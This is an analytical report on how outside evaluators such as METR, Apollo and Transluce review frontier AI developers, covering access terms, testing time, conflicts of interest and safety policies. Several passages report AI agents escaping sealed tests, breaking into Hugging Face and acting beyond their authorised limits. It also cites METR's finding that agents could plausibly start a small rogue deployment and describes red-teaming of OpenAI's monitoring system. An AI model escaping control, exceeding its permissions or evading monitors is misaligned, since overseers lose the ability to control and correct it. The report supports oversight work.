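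METR agreed to investigate all four incidents on much better terms than the team at OpenAI had. It got eight weeks, which the two sides could extend. It could also look at transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which is valuable because a company that doesn't know when a problem began can easily choose too short a period. Anthropic's staff could also share confidential information with METR.

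### Anthropic's three tiers

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that he wanted evaluators such as METR to verify that Anthropic kept its safety commitments and to assess how well its models followed human intentions. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a similar pledge on 12 September, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

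On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access to its systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says they received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues.

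UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, based on a TechCrunch report, describes a three-tier system with METR at the top.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluators named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Enough for a narrow review | Only with Anthropic's permission | SecureBio, among others |
| Middle | More information than in the lowest tier | Without Anthropic's approval | – |
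| Highest | Close to an employee's | Without Anthropic's approval, though it can request limited redactions | METR |

Anthropic gives up its veto at the middle tier, which probably matters more for independence than the extra access at the top tier. The right to publish lets an evaluator with only a moderate amount of information warn the public, while an evaluator who needs permission can warn only the company, even after seeing everything. The lowest tier could conflict with SecureBio's policy, which gives developers no authority to remove unfavourable results.

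At the highest tier, Anthropic can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of a model's architecture. METR can say what kind of material it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified. This is an improvement on the Frontier Risk Report, where METR didn't mention every redaction.

It is too early to judge the placement by its results. In November METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models might have crossed a threshold for speeding up AI research, but the 11-week study behind that disagreement must have begun in August, before Anthropic announced the placement.

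### What OpenAI has delivered

OpenAI moved more slowly and offered less. On 22 September it published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, notes that one principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This delay makes sense for a security hole, which criminals could use as soon as they read about it, but less sense for a finding that the company ignored its own rules, since there may be nothing to fix before the public hears about it.

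The company announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks differ a good deal, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It is assessing four claims, including that training didn't encourage models to work against the company's intentions.
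- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, and can set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two sides intend to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

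Goodfire is supplementing OpenAI's own safety work, not checking it, while Transluce's task is closest to a methodological review.

Many safety researchers thought the programme fell well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had narrow tasks, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. thezvi adds that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged that METR's task was narrower than METR had proposed.

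OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of work, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list of what that access may include, depending on each assessor's needs, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems.

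Access to training data and source code goes well beyond what an ordinary test of a finished model requires. Six people with four months to test four clear claims may do so more thoroughly than a team with permission to look anywhere. But OpenAI had to agree to every task, so the assessors are less likely to find its worst problem if nobody at the company thought to ask about it.

### Talking to employees

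Apollo's agreement with OpenAI sets rules for conversations with OpenAI's staff. OpenAI approves in advance a list of employees the assessors can talk to, and the assessors can ask to speak to others. If someone who isn't on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

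The confirmation rule guards against publishing office rumours, and the right to report a refusal gives it some force. The approved list is harder to defend. An employee worried about a safety test may not want the company to know, but under these rules the company finds out before the employee can say much. Anthropic's practice of encouraging staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues avoids this problem, at least in principle.

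Whether employees would talk freely became a more serious concern in the autumn. On 1 October, OpenAI said it had fired three people for mishandling sensitive information, including in work that involved an outside evaluator (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*). Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni all worked on safety or alignment. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during the Hugging Face inquiry.

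The former employees called the company's reasons a pretext. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak wrote that he was told he was dismissed over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property and invited it to send the three any specific concerns. In an open letter, the three said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also warned that the dismissals were discouraging their former colleagues from speaking openly.

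OpenAI denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. Its research leaders said in a statement on 9 October (reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*) that an investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, but they did not say what the breach was. They said they agreed with the letter about preserving people's ability to monitor models and were finalising contracts with outside assessors.

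Outsiders can't settle this dispute. OpenAI may have evidence that it is keeping private, as employers often do, and the three researchers have an obvious interest in having their version believed. The Free Press Journal notes that the Wall Street Journal, which first reported the story, did not connect the dismissals to the Hugging Face inquiry. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but that mainly reflects OpenAI's reputation.

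Even if OpenAI was entirely right, the case could make its employees more cautious. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding the same mistake, so their safest course is to tell assessors nothing. A company could reduce this effect by publishing a rule on what staff may tell assessors and promising not to punish anyone who follows it. OpenAI's approved list helps somewhat, because the people on it at least know they have permission to talk.

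### Fees, donations and other business

Before the METR placement, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work, and Anthropic pays for it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

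Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture in December 2025 and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

The evaluators' objection is strong. Accenture makes money by helping its clients use Claude, so a damaging report on Anthropic could hurt Accenture's sales. Paying Faculty's fee through a neutral fund, as the Gujarat reforms did for pollution auditors, would not remove that conflict of interest. In Accenture's favour, a large firm can probably supply more people than a nonprofit, and it would risk its reputation with other clients if it concealed a serious problem. Anthropic accepts that nobody has settled the standards for funding, access and reporting.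 When it chose Accenture, it was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs.

METR relies mainly on donations for funding and does not accept them from employees of the leading AI companies. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues instead that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work, as they would be in larger and more established industries. Donations can dry up, and few organisations can raise as much as METR, so a rule against fees would probably leave the field with very few evaluators.

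METR still depends on companies for access, however much it receives in donations. With $71 million it could buy the tokens that companies now give it, but no donor can give it access to an unreleased model. A developer that disliked METR's findings could end that access without breaking any financial agreement.

### Whether six people are enough

Global Security Mag collected reactions to the METR placement from computer security professionals. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argued that six people can't audit a leading AI company. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the supervision of large banks, where regulators keep permanent inspectors. Krell pointed out that banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expected METR's six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was much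 more enthusiastic and hoped other companies would do the same.

Krell is right about the volume. Six people each reading 100 transcripts every working day would need about 60 years to read the 9.2 million that Anthropic's first scan flagged. The incidents were also so rare that a random sample would almost certainly miss them all.

But an embedded team has better uses for its time than reading everything. Six people can ask how the company chose which transcripts to scan, the step that went wrong in July. They can also plant a few altered transcripts and see whether the company's software finds them. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did something similar at OpenAI in October 2026, spending three weeks attacking its monitoring system and discovering several new vulnerabilities. A small team can do a lot of this work, but it will have to leave some parts of the company unexamined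 and should list those parts in its report.

### Keeping the company's secrets

AI companies often cite security as a reason to limit what outsiders see, and on 31 August METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In one, in March, attackers stole a key that gave them access to public models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR didn't notice sooner partly because it often runs very large tests and partly because a developer had given it the credits for free, so there was no bill to alert it.

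In May a different set of attackers, possibly looking for access to unreleased models, probed METR's public systems. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database containing some sensitive results. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. METR believes the attackers never discovered it and that no sensitive information leaked in either incident. METR has since hired a head of security, separated its public systems from its internal ones and added alerts for unusual spending.

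These incidents give developers a legitimate reason to ask how an evaluator protects their data. They don't show that evaluators are less careful than developers, whose own agents had escaped from tests that were supposed to be sealed. METR's defences also seem to have protected the most sensitive information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only researchers working directly on an unreleased model know about it, and they refer to it by a codename. The researcher whose key the attackers stole in March had no access to sensitive material.

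Outside evaluators can also cause security problems while running tests. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, with a faulty setup that left internet access open. Anthropic now requires partners to meet certain conditions before they run unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards.

Evaluators who work in the company's offices on its laptops can leave most sensitive data with the company, so an attack on the evaluators' own servers would expose less of it. But the company may be able to see which files they open and which tests they run. An evaluator investigating the company's conduct would want a written promise that nobody under investigation can look at records of this activity.

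## Shortened, late and missing checks at AI developers

Evaluators with good access still need time to use it, and AI developers have often given them little. Some of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which have no reason to falsely claim that they rushed. Evaluators have also described how long they had, though they depend on the companies for future access and may play down their complaints. The most dramatic claims come from people who spoke anonymously to reporters, and outsiders can't check them.

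### One week for GPT-4o

In May 2024 OpenAI launched GPT-4o, its first big chance to apply its new safety framework. Three unnamed people who knew how the testing had gone told The Washington Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry so that OpenAI could meet a launch date its leaders had set. One complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

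A representative of the team responsible for the tests, who also spoke anonymously, confirmed that they had taken a single week but considered that long enough. The representative said the schedule had been "squeezed" and the company was rethinking its approach. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful, and said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

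The hurry also affected OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose advice was the closest thing the company had to an internal second report. The group receives a scorecard of a model's risks and advises the company's leaders on what to change. The test team warned the group that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

OpenAI did take some sensible precautions. The testing team practised for weeks so that it could start testing as soon as the model was ready. In April it had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests found something alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A fallback like this makes it much easier to act on alarming results, because the company can keep its launch date, but it doesn't help if a rushed test misses a fault.

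The public had been using GPT‑4o for 87 days before anyone outside OpenAI could read how its safety tests had gone. The model launched on 13 May 2024, and OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card*, which reports the results, is dated 8 August.

### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to evaluate new models, where it had once given them months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. The Financial Times based its story on eight unnamed people, who were either OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). Many other outlets repeated the story, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025), but they don't add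 any confirmation because they all rely on the same eight people.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could reasonably explain part of the change, and OpenAI was probably still working out how to test such a capable model when it evaluated GPT-4. But automation mostly saves time on running tests, and someone still has to read the transcripts and find out why the model failed.

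METR reported that in February 2025 it got an early checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before OpenAI released the model. In April it wrote that it had tested o3 in a fairly short time and with only simple agent software. All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, includes a correction that METR had not meant that it had less time with o3 than with its predecessor, o1. METR's statements therefore support the claim that testing was short, but not that it was getting shorter.

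Short tests also tend to underestimate what a model can do. When METR tested early versions of o1 in 2024, it couldn't confidently put an upper limit on their abilities in the time it had. Many of the failures looked fixable, and small improvements to the agent software raised performance a lot. A tester who runs out of time before making such fixes will probably report that the model is less capable than it is.

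Companies told the Future of Life Institute later in 2025 that the longest continuous access any outside tester had before a release was two to three weeks at OpenAI, three to five weeks at Google DeepMind and more than five weeks at xAI. These are maximums, so a typical tester may have had much less. The institute also reports that UK AISI got access to an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September, a week before Anthropic released the model.

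The complaint came up again in July 2026, when Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quoted unnamed testers who sometimes had days instead of weeks for their tests. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, attributed the short testing periods to testers' dependence on the companies, which grant access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side".

### How late the outside reviews were

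Some outside assessments come out on launch day, while others take months. The table compares the dates of METR's published work with the dates of the models and reports it assessed. The dates of METR's work come from its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* and its list of updates.

| Model or report | Released | METR's assessment | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Evaluation, 7 August 2024 | 86 days |
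| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | Evaluation, 27 February 2025 | None |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | Evaluation, 16 April 2025 | None |
| Anthropic's pilot sabotage report | 28 October 2025 | Review, 28 October 2025 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Review of its sabotage report, 12 March 2026 | 35 days |
| Anthropic's February risk report | 24 February 2026 | Review of the section on automated research, 8 May 2026 | 73 days |
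| Anthropic's August risk report | 14 August 2026 | Review of the section on misalignment, 20 October 2026 | 67 days |
| Anthropic's August risk report | 14 August 2026 | Review of the section on automated research, 5 November 2026 | 83 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | Summary of evaluation, 22 September 2026 | None |

Assessments published sooner aren't necessarily better. METR published its GPT-4.5 results on launch day after a week with an early checkpoint, whereas the review that took 83 days was based on an 11-week study with far more access. The pilot was both timely and thorough because Anthropic held its own report until the review was ready.

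Even when a review is published late, the company may have received the findings earlier. METR (2025) published its summary of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments in October, but it had examined the methods and made 17 recommendations before OpenAI released the models. The recommendations went to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group, so the decision-makers could use the review in time.

METR can't have finished its reviews of Opus 4.6 and the February report before the model's release, since both reviews relied on evidence from after it. The delay wasn't necessarily Anthropic's fault, because the dates don't show when METR started or how many people it could spare. Few developers publish a risk report for anyone to review.

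By the time a review is ready, the models it covers may no longer be the most important ones. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described the company's models as of 15 July. The report was 186 pages long, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), so a careful review was bound to take a while. When METR published its last review of the report, 113 days after 15 July, Anthropic had already released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

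### What a late review can still do

METR's review of the February report shows how timing can change a verdict. METR wrote that, based on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk from automated research was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a major field of research.

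Public use is fairly good evidence about a model's abilities, because many people try to get impressive work out of it, but it is weaker evidence about rare, serious faults. Suppose 10% of models have such a fault, and a faulty model has a 10% chance each month of causing an incident that outsiders would notice. After three months without an incident, the chance that a model has the fault falls only from 10% to about 7.5%.

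A late review can still correct the record and improve the next report. In the February report, for example, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". It also recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options for future surveys. If the findings are serious, the company can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't undo harm already done or recall a model that people have downloaded.

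Anthropic published its 2025 pilot before settling every disagreement with the reviewers, which Bowman and colleagues considered prudent "given the timeliness of this issue". Timeliness was a good reason to publish the report, because readers got the company's argument and the objections together, and nobody could hold up publication by refusing to agree. It would be a much worse reason to release a model, because users would be exposed to the risk while the reviewers still disputed it.

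### Why the time runs out

A competitor's launch gives a company more to lose by waiting, as the delay calculation and the race model both suggest. A launch date that the company fixes in advance has a similar effect even without a rival, because testing comes last and any delay in building the model leaves less time for it. For GPT-4o, OpenAI's leaders fixed the date and the testers had to fit their work into the time left.

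Developers also keep changing their models, so a tester who starts early may examine a version that is never released. An unnamed former member of OpenAI's technical staff, quoted by Outsource Accelerator, called it bad practice to release a different model from the one tested. OpenAI said that the checkpoints it tested were basically identical to the released models. That may be true, but confirming it would require testing the released models too. One inexpensive check is to rerun about 50 of the original tasks on the final version. If the scores change by more than they normally do between runs, the testers need more time.

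Some checks may not happen at all. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, criticised the company for apparently not testing customised versions of its most advanced models. OpenAI had committed to such tests, which resemble its later retraining of gpt-oss. Adler praised the commitment but said the public deserved to know if OpenAI wasn't keeping it.

Even with enough days, evaluators can run out of computing budget. Axios reports that testers often share a single connection to the model, with a usage cap. Suppose a contractor wants to run 200 tasks five times each at a million tokens per run, or a billion tokens in total. With a cap of 50 million tokens a day, the work would take 20 days, and only 35% would be done after a week. Raising the cap would help as much as postponing the launch and would cost the company far less.

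Harder tests are expensive too. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that customers had asked for a hacking test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 flaws might cost $1m to $2m before anyone ran it. Few outside evaluators can afford that for every release.

### Clauses that relax a company's rules when a rival moves first

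Competition has also affected the written policies. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards (Goldman and Kahn, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Fortune, 2025). Before using the clause, OpenAI has to confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also has to keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

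In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, according to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026). The company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

A reasonable argument for such clauses is that a careful company may prevent little harm by holding back its model if attackers can already get the same dangerous ability from a rival's. The conditions in OpenAI's clause also make it harder to abuse. But the company that decides whether those conditions apply also gains from an early launch, and it may know little about the rival's safeguards. If two companies have similar clauses, each can use the other's actions to justify its own.

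These clauses weaken a second report, although they apply to safeguards and pauses and so don't directly excuse a company from commissioning one. A company might now override an objection that would once have stopped a release by arguing that a competitor has gone ahead. The second report's author should therefore also check that claim.

### What financial auditors do with too little time

Financial auditors have worked under tight time limits for decades, and researchers have asked them how they cope, keeping their answers anonymous. Audit firms give each job a budget of hours, and junior staff who exceed it may look inefficient. One way to stay within the budget is to sign off early, which means marking a step as complete without finishing it or recording the omission.

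Financial auditors seem to cut corners often when they are short of time. More than half of those surveyed in Coram, Ng and Woodliff (2003), *A Survey of Time Budget Pressure and Reduced Audit Quality Among Australian Auditors*, admitted to practices that reduced the quality of their work. Kelley and Margheim (1990), in *The Impact of Time Budget Pressure, Personality, and Leadership Variables on Dysfunctional Auditor Behavior*, found that such shortcuts became more frequent as budgets got tighter, but less frequent when the pressure was extreme. Perhaps auditors with a hopeless budget stop trying to meet it. If AI evaluators behave similarly, a deadline that is slightly too short could do more hidden damage than one that is far too short, because evaluators with far too little time will probably say openly that their work is unfinished, as METR did with o3.

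Some auditors finish their work on their own time and don't record the extra hours. The work may be fine, but the firm concludes that the time budget was realistic and sets the same one next year. An AI company could also wrongly conclude that a week is enough for safety tests if its testers work nights to finish.

These surveys rely on what auditors were willing to admit, and they can't prove that the budgets caused the shortcuts. Auditing, unlike investigating a new model, also involves many routine steps that are easy to mark as done. Still, the remedy is simple enough to be worth copying. Each second report could list the steps its author planned, the steps they finished and the hours they actually worked. The chief executive could then tell a check that found no problems from one that wasn't finished.

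### When a company does hold back

Poor safety test results sometimes stop a planned launch. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters (2026) attributed the decision to internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). This is a press account of an internal decision, but it describes a costly choice by a company with strong competitors.

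The case is less useful as evidence about second reports, because OpenAI's own tests found the problem. It shows that a first report can stop a launch when the finding is clear and the leaders are willing to listen. OpenAI's leaders may have been unusually receptive that month, since the company was under heavy public scrutiny and its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. The same finding might have had less effect a year earlier.

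Companies can also have good reasons to skip a second report. Many releases are small updates to a model that somebody has already checked thoroughly. According to the Future of Life Institute, the European Union's code of practice for AI developers allows for this. Companies that sign it must have qualified outsiders assess their models, unless a model is already proven to be comparably safe or the company can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts.

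The exemption for similar models is sensible as long as the company compares each update with the last version that outsiders fully checked. If it compares each update only with the one before, small changes can add up. If each of ten updates improves a dangerous ability by 5%, the ability improves by 63% in total, though no single update looks important enough to trigger a new check.

Security is another reason, though it is usually a better argument for having evaluators work on the company's premises than for having none.

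The last defence of skipping a second check is that it may only repeat the first. If the contractor would run the same tasks with the same harness, the company loses little without the rerun, as long as it spends the time on a different kind of test. OpenAI describes its independent evaluations as a supplement to the tests its safety framework requires. This leaves outsiders room to try something new, but it also makes their work easier to drop when a launch is running late.

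### Reviewing companies on a regular schedule

METR has responded to launch pressure by moving towards reviews that aren't tied to launches. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each company periodically as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, was the first attempt at this, and a second exercise ran from August to October.

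METR has since proposed that a regular assessment should analyse incidents inside the company and check whether training might be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. The assessment would also examine whether the company's own AI agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them, and measure how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

With regular reviews, nobody has to postpone a product while the reviewers finish. The reviews can also cover the period before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal testing. Regular reviews can also find safeguards that fail between launches. Anthropic's August report disclosed a gap in a safety classifier, software that screens for dangerous content. According to ai.rud.is, the company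 hadn't noticed the gap for eleven months. Testing only each new model could easily miss such a gap.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) claims that the first exercise also allowed a firmer conclusion than earlier projects had. METR found that AI agents inside the four companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It found that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down.

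But reviews on this schedule can come late. With a review every six months, a model released at a random time will be out for three months on average before the next one, and a company could release several models between reviews. The first exercise covered February and March, and METR published it about seven weeks after the period ended. METR also expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so a twice-yearly review could miss the change that is most important to catch.

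Periodic review still puts some time pressure on reviewers, because the company decides when to hand over its data and the reviewers need to publish before their findings go out of date. No launch depends on the result, so the company has less reason to rush the reviewers but also less reason to do what they recommend.

A company could reduce these problems by combining a periodic review with a short check before each major launch. The reviewers would already know the company's systems, so the pre-launch check could focus on what had changed since their last visit. A late launch would still put pressure on this check, but there would be less work to cut. The company could also agree in advance that if the reviewers needed more time with the new version, it would launch the last version they had checked, much as OpenAI planned to do with GPT-4o.

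## What company policies, standards and laws require

A company can drop the careful checks it planned when a launch is running late, unless something obliges it to keep them. The obligation might come from its own safety framework, a code it has signed, or the law. None of the policies and laws in the table below requires both an internal and an external second report before every release.

The entries for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which compared the frameworks of 12 companies. These entries describe the policies as they stood before February 2026, and the companies may have changed them since.

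| Policy or law | Separate review inside the company | Outside review | Timing | If the developer skips it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Internal feedback required, but no rule on who gives it | Required for heavily redacted reports on its most capable models, or if its trust asks | After the chief executive approves the report | Possibly a fine in California |
| OpenAI | Advisory group reviews test reports, but leaders can decide without it | Mostly optional | Internal review normally comes before the decision | Nothing, where review is optional |
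| Google DeepMind | Unnamed "governance bodies" | Optional | Up to the company | Nothing |
| Meta | No internal audit | Optional | Up to the company | Nothing |
| xAI | Reviews its own compliance, without an independent audit | Optional | Up to the company | Nothing |
| Illinois | No separate review required | Audit of compliance | Every year from 2028, not tied to releases | Fine of up to $1m, then up to $3m |
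| California | – | Only what the developer's own framework promises | – | Fine of up to $1m for breaking its framework |
| EU code of practice | – | Required for companies that sign, with exemptions | For each model, unless exempt | Harder to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act |
| White House accord | Monitoring, which the test team could do | Pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator | – | Nothing, because the pledge is voluntary |

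### When Anthropic has to call in outsiders

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, the company's own experts assess the risks and draft a risk report. Anthropic then collects internal feedback on weak methods and missing evidence, and usually consults some outsiders it trusts. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report and the feedback and make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust see the report and the internal feedback afterwards.

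This feedback is close to an internal second report, because the chief executive reads it alongside the report. But the policy has no rule about who gives the feedback, so some of it could come from people who work for those who wrote the report.

Anthropic has to commission an outside review of a report only if the report covers a model that Anthropic believes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the risk for themselves. The trust can also ask for a review of any report, but it has had this power only since April 2026, according to Anthropic (2026).

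Anthropic decides whether its own model has crossed the threshold. This is a weakness because, if Anthropic underestimates the model, it is also not subject to the check most likely to reveal the mistake. The trust's power to ask for a review helps because it does not depend on what Anthropic concludes about the model.

The wording of Anthropic's policy affects the dispute over how fast its research is moving. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration", where AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly accounts for much of the change. On this wording, the whole speed-up counts, not just the part AI caused, so METR's estimate of 1.9 times is a better comparison than the 1.7 left after removing other causes. Even 1.9 may be too low, because METR's baseline was the company's recent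 past, while the policy's baseline is the progress Anthropic would expect without much help from AI.

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish article citing the Financial Times. If that part was the research threshold, the next heavily redacted risk report will need an outside review.

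Even when Anthropic's policy requires an outside review, the review starts after the chief executive has approved the report. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewer within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. Risk reports come out every three to six months, not with each model, so if a model is released just after one report, six months could pass before the next, and about five more weeks before an outsider's comments. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks, but the policy doesn't require outsiders to review it. The company hopes to have outside reviews finished before the board sees the report, and may require this later.

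The rules on who can be a reviewer are much stricter. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Nobody working on the review, and nobody above them in their organisation, can be related to, living with or romantically involved with anyone at Anthropic. The trust has to approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers can't reveal confidential information, but otherwise they can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. These are better terms than METR had for its October review, which Anthropic could have vetoed.

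### What the other developers promise

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, which they took from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions, and a firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may" do something. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked that the scoring was consistent across companies.

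Anthropic came first overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, Meta with 21%, Google DeepMind with 20% and xAI with 16%. On internal audit, Anthropic got 25%, Google DeepMind and xAI got 10%, and OpenAI and Meta got 0%. On external audit, Anthropic got 75%, OpenAI got 50%, and the other three got 10% each. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that promises an external audit every year, got the highest score for external audit, 90%. The researchers disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, had helped G42 write its framework.

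OpenAI scored 0% for internal audit, but its Safety Advisory Group does check the tests, and the company scored 90% on another criterion for that group. The group comes closer to providing an internal second report than an audit department would, because it considers what the results mean. But OpenAI's leaders can make a decision without the group, and the board can reverse that decision only if it learns of the problem.

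xAI's promises became weaker during 2025. In February it committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August it had dropped that commitment and said only that it "may" show unredacted documents to vetted outside testers. Meta consults outside experts "where relevant", which leaves the company to decide when that is.

None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators write their findings without interference. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, so Anthropic's score doesn't reflect the freedom to publish that it now offers its reviewers.

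The scores measure what companies have written down, not what they do. A company could score well and still break its promises, or score badly because its framework is vague even though its staff are careful. For example, xAI's framework committed it to sharing test results, but it released its Grok 4 model without a system card. The scores also depend heavily on what the researchers chose to count. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

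The Future of Life Institute surveyed companies about what they do in practice. The answers included facts that no framework contains, such as the longest time any outside tester had with a model before release. But companies wrote the answers themselves, so they could describe their best case and leave out the rest. The institute also rates companies in its AI Safety Index, which Stelling and colleagues describe as covering 33 indicators in six areas. A broader index can include good practice that a framework leaves out, but where it relies on a company's own account, it can't show whether that account is true.

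### The Illinois audit law

Illinois has gone further than other American states by requiring audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 7 July 2026, and nothing in California or New York law matches its audit requirement, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' summary, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law closely follows California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act in most other respects.

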